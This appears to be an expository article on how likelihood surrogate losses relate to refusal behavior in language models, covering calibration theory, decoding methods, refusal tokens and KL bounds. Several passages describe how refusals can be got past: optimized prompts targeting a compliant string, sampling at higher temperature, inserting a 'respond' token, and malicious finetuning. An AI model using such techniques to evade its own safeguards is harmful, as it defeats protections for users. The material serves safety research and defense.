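# When optimizing a likelihood surrogate does and does not produce the intended model behavior

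## What a token-level loss measures and what a behavioral goal asks

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes a response by picking one token, appending it and repeating. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to make chosen texts more probable. Attackers look for prompts that make a chosen bad text more probable.

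Developers and attackers both use the probability of a particular text as a stand-in for the behavior they want. A developer wants a model that declines a dangerous request however someone words it, and an attacker wants any usable answer. In statistics, a loss is a score that measures how badly a model does. A surrogate loss is one that people optimize because the real goal is too hard to optimize directly. The target loss expresses the real goal, for instance by assigning 1 to a wrong decision and 0 to a right one. Whether lowering the surrogate loss also lowers the target loss depends on the two losses and on how the model turns its probabilities into text.

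### The probability of a response

A model never scores a whole response in one go. It scores each token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of the response is the product, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. Suppose a request for help with a burglary meets the refusal "I can't help", and suppose this is three tokens long. The model gives "I" a probability of 0.8, "can't" a probability of 0.9 once "I" is there, and "help" a probability of 0.95 after that. The refusal then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. (Real models also put a probability on stopping, which the example leaves out.)

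The token-level loss, also called log loss or cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability, summed over the tokens of a reference text. For the refusal, the loss is 0.223 + 0.105 + 0.051 = 0.38. This equals the negative logarithm of the refusal's probability, 0.684, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Minimizing this loss is therefore the same as maximizing the likelihood of the training text, as the definitions in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) make explicit. The loss is zero only if every reference token has probability 1, and it has no upper limit.

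Theory usually sums the token losses, while training code usually averages them, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) notes. This difference changes what a "low" loss means. The average for the refusal is about 0.127. A 100-token response with the same average has a total loss of 12.7 and a probability of about 3 in a million, so a model can have a low average loss and almost never produce the reference text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that current models have a modest per-token loss, but the loss of a whole sequence generally grows with its length.

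Each training step raises the probability of the reference token. The probabilities at a position add up to 1, so the combined probability of the other tokens must fall, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) attributes their suppression to this constraint alone. The loss does not distinguish between these other tokens. In the example, tokens other than "I" have a combined probability of 0.2 at the first position, and the loss there is 0.223 whether all of that 0.2 is on "Sorry" or on "Sure".

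### A behavior is a set of responses

A behavioral goal concerns a set of responses that count as the same outcome. In a reply to a request about burglary, "Sorry" and "Sure" are very different openings. Other differences in wording don't change the outcome. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which are all the same answer. A model's token probabilities partly reflect its uncertainty over such phrasings. Safety goals also cover sets of responses. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), a model meets the goal by refusing outright or by offering a safe alternative, so some of the wanted responses contain no words of refusal.

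Membership in the set is a yes-or-no matter, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides it. The probability of a behavior B on a prompt x is the sum over its members:

P(B | x) = sum of p(y | x) over all responses y in B

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the total probability of all responses that show a given behavior the elicitation probability of the prompt. Nobody can compute it by listing those responses, because there are too many possible responses to check. The small models studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 112 trillion three-token responses. At eighteen tokens there are more than 10⁸⁴ possible responses, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Scholten, Günnemann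 and Schwinn (2024) make the same comparison in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* and conclude that in practice one can only learn about the distribution by sampling responses from it.

One can estimate how often a behavior occurs by sampling responses and taking the share in which a judge finds it. This works well for common behaviors but badly for rare ones. If a behavior has a probability far below 1/n, then n samples will nearly always show none of it, and as Wu and Hilton observe, the resulting estimate of zero doesn't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Scholten and colleagues propose reporting a statistical upper limit instead of the share alone. By their formula, if none of a thousand responses is bad, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would mean about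 three thousand bad responses in a million such requests.

### Why a likelihood takes the place of the goal

Training needs a gradient as well as an estimate. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For the likelihood of a fixed text, the gradient takes little computation, because the model produces the probability of every token in one pass over the text, and each probability varies smoothly with the weights.

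A small change to a model's weights usually leaves its response, and therefore the verdict on it, unchanged. The slope of the verdict with respect to the weights is zero nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps where the text changes. The probability of the behavior is smooth because it is a sum of smooth terms, but it can only be estimated from samples, and picking a token is not a differentiable step. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, which tries responses out and reinforces those that succeed, as a workaround for this obstacle. When rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic gradient estimate in reinforcement learning comes entirely from the successful samples. If a response of the wanted kind turns up once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 100 samples will contain none 99 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a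 batch.

Jones and colleagues study rare model behaviors, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. To measure how likely a model is to do this, they could compute the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, which takes a single pass through the model, or sample many responses and check each for useful content. They acknowledge that the fixed sentence's probability may not reflect the real chance of useful instructions and that repeated sampling comes closer to what they want to know. They still relied on measures computed from token probabilities for most of their experiments, because repeated sampling takes so much compute.

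Surrogate losses long predate language models. Classification algorithms replaced the number of wrong decisions with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which a computer could minimize efficiently. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) weighs the statistical consequences of that replacement against the computational gain. Language models lose part of the gain because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but the loss is still smooth, and the statistical consequences of using a surrogate remain.

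### Two uses of the same likelihood

Refusal training and attacks on a model pull on the same formula, p(y | x), from different ends.

| | Refusal training | Attack through the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | the prompts and the written refusals | the weights and the target string |
| Changes | the weights | the prompt |
| Likelihood that goes up | that of a refusal | that of an unwanted response |
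| Real goal | no harmful help, in any wording | harmful help, in any wording |

The target string is the fixed text whose likelihood the objective raises; for an attack it is typically the start of a compliant answer. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) put both uses into one expression in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, a paper on defending models:

log p(harmful response | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

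Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for an attack, a disturbance δ of the input that makes the expression large. The outer step trains the model to refuse under that attack by changing the weights to make the expression small. The disturbance acts on the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens, so the inner search can also use a gradient. The disturbance doesn't have to correspond to anything a user could type.

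In the setup of *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), an attacker picks one unsafe output and looks for a prompt that produces it, while the defender has to prevent all unsafe outputs. An attacker who has the model's weights isn't limited to changing prompts and can also retrain the model on harmful examples with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses this threat.

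### Greedy decoding and sampling

A language model's behavior depends partly on the method that turns its probabilities into text. The two basic methods are greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities.

In the three-token refusal, each token has a probability above one half and is therefore the most likely at its position, so greedy decoding produces "I can't help" every time. Sampling produces it 68.4 percent of the time, and the other 31.6 percent may be refusals in other words or instructions for the burglary. The token-level loss is 0.38 with either decoding method.

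The temperature setting adjusts the randomness of sampling. At temperature 1, tokens are sampled with the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures flatten these probabilities. For example, at temperature 2, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would instead have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, so the probability of a behavior on a fixed prompt can only be 0 or 1. Wu and Hilton therefore estimate probabilities at temperature 0 over randomly drawn prompts.

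In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often sampling produces an answer to a prompt that a model refuses under greedy decoding. They collected the prompts that each of seven open-weight models, of up to 27 billion parameters, refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten samples per prompt. At temperature 1, between 3 and 17 percent of these prompts, depending on the model, yielded at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At temperature 2, the range was 14.5 to 38 percent. A panel of three classifier models judged the responses and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 45 of 50 responses. The prompts include harmless ones that a model refused needlessly, so these figures are not rates of harmful help. They show that one greedy response per prompt can miss a good deal of the model's output distribution.

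Greedy decoding is less repeatable than its definition suggests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with five random seeds at each temperature. A judge labeled every response as refusing, partly complying or complying. The label changed across seeds for 13 to 24 percent of prompts at temperature 1, and for 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0, where it should never change. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to rounding in the graphics processors and noise in the judge.

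The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters most when tests use one and users get the other. The providers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used sampling by default when *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) examined the models. Yet *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most evaluations of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model, still rely on greedy decoding. Scholten and colleagues found that plain sampling recovered much of the information that had seemed to be gone in greedy tests.

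### Three questions about a surrogate

Suppose a model receives two dangerous requests, A and B, and the first token of each response determines whether it refuses or complies. At first, the refusal token has probability 0.6 on both requests, and the average loss is 0.51. After some training, the probability is 0.95 on A and 0.45 on B, and the average loss has fallen to 0.42.

In this example, reaching the lowest possible loss produces the right behavior, because a loss of zero means the model is certain to refuse both requests. In general, whether this happens depends on the data, because the log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training text. If responses in the training text comply with a kind of request 60 percent of the time, the model with the lowest loss also complies 60 percent of the time when sampled, and always complies under greedy decoding. For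 a single decision among fixed options, a surrogate is called classification-calibrated if minimizing it gives the right decision.

Real training runs don't reach the minimum loss, so it also matters whether a nearly minimal loss gives nearly right behavior. In the example, any average loss below 0.34 guarantees a refusal probability above one half on both requests, which is enough for greedy decoding to refuse. For two-way decisions, Bartlett and colleagues proved general bounds of this type, which limit the excess risk in decisions (the average target loss minus the lowest attainable) in terms of the excess risk in the surrogate. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) notes that much less is known when an adversary can alter the inputs.

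A property that holds exactly at a loss's minimum can fail in a trained model that has not reached it. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examines a loss for systems that either classify an image or hand it to a human expert. At its minimum, the loss gives both the right decision about when to hand over and the correct probability that the expert is right. In a trained model, the estimate of that probability was greater than 1 on 39.4 percent of test images. The model was close enough to the minimum for its decisions about when to hand over, but not for its probability estimates.

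Whether a decrease in the loss improves behavior can depend on the decoding method. In the example, the average chance of compliance under sampling fell from 40 to 30 percent, but under greedy decoding the model used to refuse both requests and now complies with B. A decrease can also leave the greedy choice unchanged, as when the probability of a refusal token rises from 0.51 to 0.99 and its loss falls by 0.66. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) explains that cross-entropy keeps pushing the likelihoods apart where a loss with a fixed margin would stop.

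Chen and colleagues trained a model on a graph reasoning task and tracked its KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from using the model's distribution in place of the true one. They also tracked coverage, which is poor when many responses from the data have far less probability under the model than under the true distribution. The divergence improved throughout training, but coverage at times got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was less likely to find a correct answer in many tries than the checkpoint they chose with a procedure aimed at coverage.

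## When minimizing one loss guarantees a good decision

The strongest guarantees for a surrogate loss apply to choices between two options, such as refusing a prompt or complying with it. Bartlett and colleagues' theory for this case applies directly to a language model if a single token determines the choice.

### The loss at one kind of prompt

Suppose a kind of prompt appears many times in the training data, with a fraction η of its labels being "refuse" and the rest "comply". The model gives the prompt a score α, which corresponds to a refusal probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). Under greedy decoding, the model refuses if α is positive, which is the same as q being above one half.

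The surrogate loss is φ(α) if the label is "refuse" and φ(−α) if it is "comply", for some function φ. Its average over the labels is

C(α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

For log loss, φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α)) = −ln q. The average loss is then −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = η. If 70 percent of the labels are "refuse", the lowest average loss is 0.611 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

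If a model's loss is lower than the lowest loss possible with the wrong decision, its decision must be right. At η = 0.7, a model that doesn't favor refusal has its lowest loss at q = 0.5, where the loss is ln 2 = 0.693, or 0.082 above the minimum. Any model within 0.082 of the minimum on these prompts therefore refuses them under greedy decoding. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if such a gap exists for every η except one half, where the two decisions are equally good.

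### A test for convex losses

A convex loss φ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at a score of 0 and its derivative there is negative. The slope of the average loss at 0 is (2η − 1) φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative, the average loss falls toward positive scores when most labels are "refuse" and toward negative scores when most are "comply". Because the average loss is convex, its minimum is on the side where it falls. Log loss meets the calibration condition because its slope at 0 is −1/2.

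Bartlett and colleagues also give a loss that fails, although it is strictly convex and falls steadily as the score rises. It equals e^(−2α) for scores up to 0 and e^(−α) above 0, so its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at 0. Suppose 40 percent of the labels are "refuse". Raising the score from 0 increases the average loss at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and lowering it increases the loss at a rate of 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the minimum is at exactly 0. The same happens for every share of "refuse" labels between one third and two thirds. A model at the minimum therefore gives the same score to prompts with 40 percent and 60 percent "refuse" labels, and no tie-breaking rule gets both right, even with more data or longer training.

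### How much error an excess loss allows

Log loss divided by ln 2 is never smaller than the 0-or-1 target loss, which gives a simpler but weak guarantee. On the prompts with 70 percent "refuse" labels, the lowest log loss is 0.611, which gives an error bound of 88 percent, while a model that always refuses disagrees with only 30 percent of the labels. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, point out the same weakness in the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α), for which the bound can be twice the true error even for the best possible classifier. Comparing excess losses removes this problem.

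On a kind of prompt where the share of "refuse" labels is η, a wrong decision disagrees with the labels more often than the right one by θ = |2η − 1|. At η = 0.7 this is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The psi-transform ψ(θ) is a lower limit on the excess surrogate loss that must accompany an excess error of θ. For a calibrated convex loss it equals φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2), where H(η) is the lowest average loss at η. For log loss, φ(0) is ln 2 and H is the entropy of the labels, which gives

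ψ(θ) = ((1 + θ)/2) ln(1 + θ) + ((1 − θ)/2) ln(1 − θ)

The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is that, for every model and every distribution of prompts and labels,

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

Because ψ is convex, the result for one kind of prompt extends to an average over many kinds. That average is over prompts from a fixed distribution, so the theorem gives no guarantee for prompts that an attacker has searched for.

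For an excess error of 0.2, the formula gives 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, so a model with an excess log loss of about 0.020 nats can make up to 20 extra wrong decisions per 100 prompts. At an excess loss of about 0.005 nats, it can still make up to 10. Since ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, and halving this bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. To guarantee at most one extra wrong decision per 100 prompts, the excess loss must be no more than about 0.00005 nats.

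These limits are attainable. If prompts are labeled "refuse" 60 percent of the time and a model refuses them with probability just under one half, its excess log loss is 0.020. Yet under greedy decoding the model always complies, so it disagrees with 60 percent of the labels instead of the 40 percent it would disagree with if it always refused.

The bound on excess error is much tighter when labels are clear-cut, and Bartlett and colleagues prove sharper bounds for distributions in which few prompts have a label share near one half. Suppose that, for every kind of prompt, 95 percent of the labels agree. A wrong decision on one kind of prompt then requires an excess loss of at least 0.495 there, so with an average excess loss of 0.020, wrong decisions can occur on at most 4 percent of prompts. The excess error is therefore at most 3.6 percentage points, compared with 20 without the assumption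 about label agreement.

Other losses have their own psi-transforms:

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error at an excess loss of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ln(1 + e^(−α)) | formula above | 0.20 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − α)² | θ² | 0.14 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | θ | 0.02 |

The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, gives by far the tightest bound on decision error, but it has a kink that slows optimization. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, studied versions of the hinge loss with the kink rounded off to varying degrees. More rounding made the loss faster to minimize but weakened the bound, so the best amount depends on both effects. The hinge column of the table is therefore not enough to compare losses, because it leaves out optimization speed and the usefulness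 of the scores themselves.

### A single refuse-or-comply token

Suppose the first token of every response is either "refuse" or "comply", and the rest of the response follows from it. On the prompts with 70 percent "refuse" labels, a model with the lowest log loss always refuses under greedy decoding and complies 30 percent of the time under sampling. The sampled decisions disagree with 42 percent of the labels (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), even though the excess log loss is zero. The psi-transform bounds the error of only the greedy decision.

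For sampling, a separate bound applies. The refusal probability can differ from the label share by at most the square root of half the excess log loss, which is 0.1 when the excess is 0.02. Whether matching the label share is desirable depends on why the labels differ. If 30 percent of the labels on a borderline request call for compliance because annotators really disagree, a model that complies 30 percent of the time reproduces that disagreement. If those labels are mistakes, sampling reproduces the mistakes, while greedy decoding removes them.

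Minimizing the sigmoid loss would instead push the refusal probability toward 1. This loss is, up to a constant factor, the probability that a sampled decision differs from the label. When 70 percent of the labels are "refuse", the average loss keeps falling as the refusal probability approaches 1, without ever reaching a minimum. The sigmoid loss isn't convex, but Bartlett and colleagues show that it is still classification-calibrated, with the same ψ(θ) = θ as the hinge loss. Two calibrated losses can therefore lead to the same greedy decision but very different behavior under sampling.

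Another option is to make the decision greedily and sample everything else, without changing the loss. Howard and colleagues built a decoding method that does this for ordinary models. It first decodes greedily and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after each of the first few tokens. If the text stays compatible with the list, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the method discards the text and samples a response from the start. At temperature 2, plain sampling preserved an average of 91.9 percent of greedy refusals across seven models, and the new method preserved 98.3 percent. The median delay was at most 4.3 percent on prompts that the models answer.

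The remaining failures occur mostly because the list doesn't cover every wording. With Qwen2.5-7B, the list missed a fifth of the greedy refusals, so the method sampled those responses instead, and about a fifth of them were no longer refusals. Across the models, most of the missed responses opened with deflection, pushback or a refusal in words that weren't on the list. The method also preserves a model's needless refusals, since it takes the greedy decision as given.

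### When one error costs more than the other

The greedy rule treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing has the lower expected loss when 9η > 1 − η, or η > 0.1. In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless refusal divided by the sum of the two losses.

Log loss supports any such threshold because its minimum is at q = η. A developer can train the model once and decide later to refuse whenever q is above 0.1, or above 0.5, or to use different thresholds for different customers. The hinge loss doesn't allow this because, as Bartlett and colleagues show, its minimum is at a score of +1 for every η above one half and −1 for every η below. A prompt with 20 percent "refuse" labels and one with 5 percent both get −1, although a threshold of 0.1 would refuse the first and answer the second. An imperfectly trained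 model's scores would still vary, but the theory doesn't relate them to the label shares. To use the hinge loss with unequal costs, a developer has to set the costs before training and build them into the loss.

The same excess log loss can also allow a worse decision when the two kinds of error have unequal weights. Suppose wrongly complying counts as much as nine needless refusals, so the threshold for refusing is 0.1. If 16.5 percent of the labels for a kind of prompt are "refuse" and the model's refusal probability is just under 0.1, the excess log loss is again 0.020. The model complies, and its expected weighted error is 9 × 0.165 = 1.485 per prompt, compared with 0.835 if it had refused. The difference is 0.65, up from 0.2 when the errors had equal weights.

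### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used a single token to represent the choice between refusing and responding. During fine-tuning, they put a special refuse token before every refusal and a respond token before every other response. The ordinary token-level loss then trains the model to predict this token from the prompt, and the response from the prompt and that token. Because the refuse token precedes every refusal, whatever its wording, its probability estimates how likely the model is to refuse.

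They trained the 8-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3 on UltraChat, a set of general conversations, and about 10,000 refusals from the CoCoNot dataset. The refusals covered unsafe requests and four other categories, such as incomplete questions and requests for the model's personal opinions. They also trained it on about 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble the ones to refuse. The test set had 1,000 prompts that the model should refuse and 379 harmless prompts that resemble them. Llama 3.1 70B judged each response and agreed with human labels on about 91 percent of a sample of 150.

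Under ordinary sampling, the token and the response nearly always matched:

| Token generated | Judged a refusal | Judged a response |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 |
| Respond | 46 | 277 |

After the refuse token, the model refused 97 percent of the time. Many of the 29 exceptions came in response to requests for personal opinions. Asked for its opinion on climate change, for example, the model generated the refuse token, explained that it had no personal opinions, and summarized the scientific consensus. The judge counted this as a response rather than a refusal, but Jain and colleagues considered it appropriate. The respond token was less reliable, with refusals making up 14 percent of the outputs that followed it.

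Adding the token also improved the model's decisions. Refusals of the harmless lookalikes fell from 18.2 to 13.3 percent, and the F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of required refusals that the model made, rose from 0.918 to 0.940. The model was also more consistent, giving the same kind of response in all five samples on 87 percent of prompts, compared with 81 percent without the token.

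A refuse token let Jain and colleagues adjust the model's refusal threshold after training. When they had the model refuse whenever the token's probability was above 0.1, it refused every unsafe request in the test, but also 22.8 percent of the harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. They got a better trade-off with a separate refuse token for each category of request. Lowering the threshold for only the two categories that the model refused too rarely raised the F1 score from 0.935 to 0.946 and barely changed the rate of needless refusals. They chose the thresholds by checking which token the model would generate first, which takes one pass through the model per prompt and no judge.

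The token's probability was more reliable for ranking prompts than for estimating refusal rates. Jain and colleagues found an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and observed refusal rates, which fell to 0.23 when the probabilities were rescaled with a temperature of 2. In theory, the costs alone set the threshold at 0.1, because the predicted probability equals the true label share when log loss is minimized. With gaps this large, a developer has to test several thresholds on labeled prompts to find the one that works best.

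The experiment is a fairly favorable case for the theory because the surrogate acts on the decision itself and the test prompts are similar to the training prompts. Jain and colleagues also assume that users aren't malicious. Someone who could insert the respond token at the start of a response could attack the mechanism, so they recommend that services not give users access to the token.

Later work kept the special token but changed where it appears. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) argue that a token placed only before refusals would resist attacks about as well as ordinary safety training. They instead trained three models of a few billion parameters each to generate a "red flag" token inside harmful answers, so that a service could catch an answer even after the model started to comply. The training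 used cross-entropy on the red flag token, plus penalties for changing the rest of the model's output. In tests under attack, they counted a response as flagged if the token's probability rose above 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. Greedy decoding would never generate a token at such probabilities, so the defense depends on reading the probability and choosing a threshold for each model.

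Models without a special token allow a rougher version of the same measurement. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) predicts refusals by adding up the probabilities of common refusal openings at the first position. Someone has to write the list of openings by hand, so the sum misses any refusal that starts differently.

### From two options to many

Without a deciding token, the model chooses among enormously many possible responses. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2017) examines how guarantees of this type change as the number of possible outputs grows. In its setup, a model scores each of k outputs and picks the one with the highest score. The calibration function, which serves the same purpose as ψ, gives the smallest excess surrogate loss that can accompany an excess target loss of ε.

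They studied a quadratic surrogate, for which they could calculate this function exactly:

Φ(f, y) = (1/2k) × sum over outputs c of (f_c + L(c, y))²

Here f_c is the score of output c, and L(c, y) is the loss from choosing c when y is correct. When the surrogate is minimized, each output's score is its negative expected loss, so the highest-scoring output has the lowest expected loss. The surrogate is therefore consistent for any target loss, though how useful this is depends on the target.

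If the target loss is 1 for any output that differs from the correct one, the calibration function is ε²/(4k). The worst case involves only two outputs, with probabilities 1/2 + ε/2 and 1/2 − ε/2. Moving each of their scores by ε/2 makes them equal, and because the surrogate averages this error over all k scores, its loss barely increases when k is large. For sequences of 20 yes-or-no positions, k is about a million, and guaranteeing ε = 0.1 requires an excess surrogate loss below 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

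The Hamming loss, which is the share of positions that are wrong, is far easier to guarantee. For T yes-or-no positions its calibration function is ε²/(8T), so with 20 positions an excess surrogate loss of 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ is enough for ε = 0.1. This is a different guarantee, though, because 0.1 now means two extra wrong positions out of 20. It also holds only if the score of a sequence is the sum of separate scores for its positions. Without this restriction, Osokin and colleagues found that the calibration function shrinks in proportion to 1/k even for the Hamming loss.

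The scale of a surrogate is arbitrary, since doubling it does not move its minimum. Osokin and colleagues therefore also bounded the number of training steps. Their bound grows as a power of k for whole-sequence error, but only as a power of log k for the Hamming loss.

A third target loss in the same paper is closer to a behavioral goal. It divides the outputs into b blocks of equal size and counts only a choice from the wrong block as an error. If all outputs within a block get the same score, the calibration function is ε²/(4b), regardless of the number of outputs. With one block of refusals and one of compliant answers, this is ε²/8. But refusals and compliant answers don't come in equal numbers, and a model that scored all refusals alike wouldn't favor fluent ones over clumsy ones. A refusal token avoids the second problem because it determines only the block, and the tokens after it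 determine the wording.

### Why log loss escapes the number of sequences

The factor 1/k belongs to the quadratic surrogate. Log loss avoids it. Its excess over whole responses is the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the model and the data can then disagree about any set of responses:

|P_model(B) − P_data(B)| ≤ √(KL/2)

The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, and it holds for every behavior B at once, including behaviors nobody considered during training. If the KL divergence on a prompt is 0.02 nats and 99 percent of the data's responses to it are refusals, the model refuses with at least 89 percent probability when sampled at temperature 1.

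Pinsker's inequality also bounds the excess error of a model that picks its most probable response. That error is at most √(2KL), the same as the general bound for two options, and at 0.02 nats this is again 0.2. Token-by-token greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable response, so this bound doesn't apply to it.

Keeping the KL divergence small over the whole response is difficult because the excess log losses of the tokens add up. For a response of 100 tokens, a total of 0.02 nats means an average of 0.0002 per token. The refusal token is easier to train in this respect because the bound on the decision includes only that token's excess loss.

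### Restricted families of models

All the guarantees so far compare a model with the best of all possible functions from prompts to scores. Osokin and colleagues restrict the scores an output can have relative to other outputs, but they still treat every prompt separately when deriving the calibration functions. Real models share weights across prompts, so improving the score on one prompt can worsen it on another.

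For example, suppose a filter's refusal score is a single weight w times the number of alarming words in the prompt. Eighty percent of prompts contain one alarming word, and the filter should refuse them. The other 20 percent are security documents submitted for translation, with ten alarming words each, and the filter should comply. Any positive w makes the filter refuse every prompt, which is wrong for 20 percent of them, while any negative w makes it comply with every prompt, which is wrong for 80 percent.

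The log loss reaches its lowest average, 0.656, at a weight of about −0.13. The filter with the lowest loss therefore makes four times as many errors as another filter in the same family. A positive weight scores the documents strongly in the wrong direction, and log loss rises steeply for confident mistakes. At a weight of 0.5, the average loss is 1.38, although the error rate is only 20 percent. Log loss is classification-calibrated, but that property relies on the score for each prompt being free to change independently.

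H-consistency is the corresponding property for a restricted family H. It requires that as a model's surrogate loss approaches the lowest in the family, its target loss also approaches the lowest in the family. The filter violates it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, criticize the classical theory for being silent about linear models and neural networks, and for covering only the limit in which the excess loss goes to zero. The second complaint fits consistency as such better than the psi-transform, which does give bounds for models short of the minimum. The bounds that they study have the form

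target excess within H + M_target ≤ Γ(surrogate excess within H + M_surrogate)

For the losses here, Γ is an increasing function, such as Γ(t) = √(2t) for log loss. Each M is a minimizability gap, which is the lowest average loss that one member of the family can reach minus the lowest average possible when a different member can be chosen for each prompt. In the filter example, choosing the weight separately for each prompt would bring both losses to zero, so the gap is 0.656 for log loss and 0.2 for the error. Even at the lowest log loss in the family, the right-hand side is √(2 × 0.656), or about 1.15. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound doesn't restrict it.

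If the family contains a model that is as good as any function, the gaps are zero and the guarantee for unrestricted functions holds. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári note that otherwise calibration functions give no neat bound on a model's error relative to the best in its family. For losses on preference pairs, there is even a negative theorem about restricted families.

An inconsistent surrogate can still be useful. Osokin and colleagues studied a target loss that puts a weight of 0.4 on choosing the exact output and 0.6 on choosing the right block, and they forced all scores within a block to be equal. The calibration function is zero below an excess target loss of 0.2, so minimizing the surrogate may leave that much error. Above 0.2, the calibration function can be exponentially larger than that of the consistent, unrestricted version, so a developer who can accept the remaining error may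 need far less training to reach it.

A large neural network is much more flexible than a filter with one weight, so its minimizability gap for a single refuse-or-comply decision is probably much smaller. The gap also depends on the distribution of prompts, and further training within the same model family doesn't reduce it.

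## From a single decision to a full response

With a refusal token, a model makes the whole decision in one prediction. In a model without one, any token can turn a response toward harmful help or away from it, so a guarantee has to be based on the loss of the full response. Pinsker's inequality gives such a guarantee for every behavior at once. Safety training often aims only to prevent a behavior that never appears in the training responses, and log loss gives a tighter bound in that case.

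### A behavior absent from the training data

For a request for help with a burglary, let B be the set of responses that give usable help. B has probability 0 under the data's distribution P and probability b under the model's distribution Q. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over responses y drawn from P, all of which lie outside B.

Let Q′ be the model's distribution over the responses outside B, rescaled to add up to 1. Then Q(y) = (1 − b) Q′(y) for each of them, and the divergence splits into two parts:

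KL(P‖Q) = −ln(1 − b) + KL(P‖Q′)

The first part comes from the probability that the model gives to B. The second comes from differences in wording among all the other responses, and it can't be negative. Dropping it gives

b ≤ 1 − exp(−KL)

*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training with responses that a reasoning model generates itself, derives Pinsker's inequality from the same split for a general event. Setting the event's probability in the data to zero gives the bound above, which is stricter than Pinsker's:

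| KL over the whole response (nats) | Limit for a behavior absent from the data | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |

A model reaches the limit exactly if it words its refusals just as the data do, because the second part is then zero, so the KL divergence alone can't support a better bound. The bound also holds for averages over prompts, since 1 − exp(−KL) is concave. A few bad examples in the data loosen the bound only slightly. If 0.1 percent of the data's responses show the behavior, the limit at 0.01 nats rises from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent.

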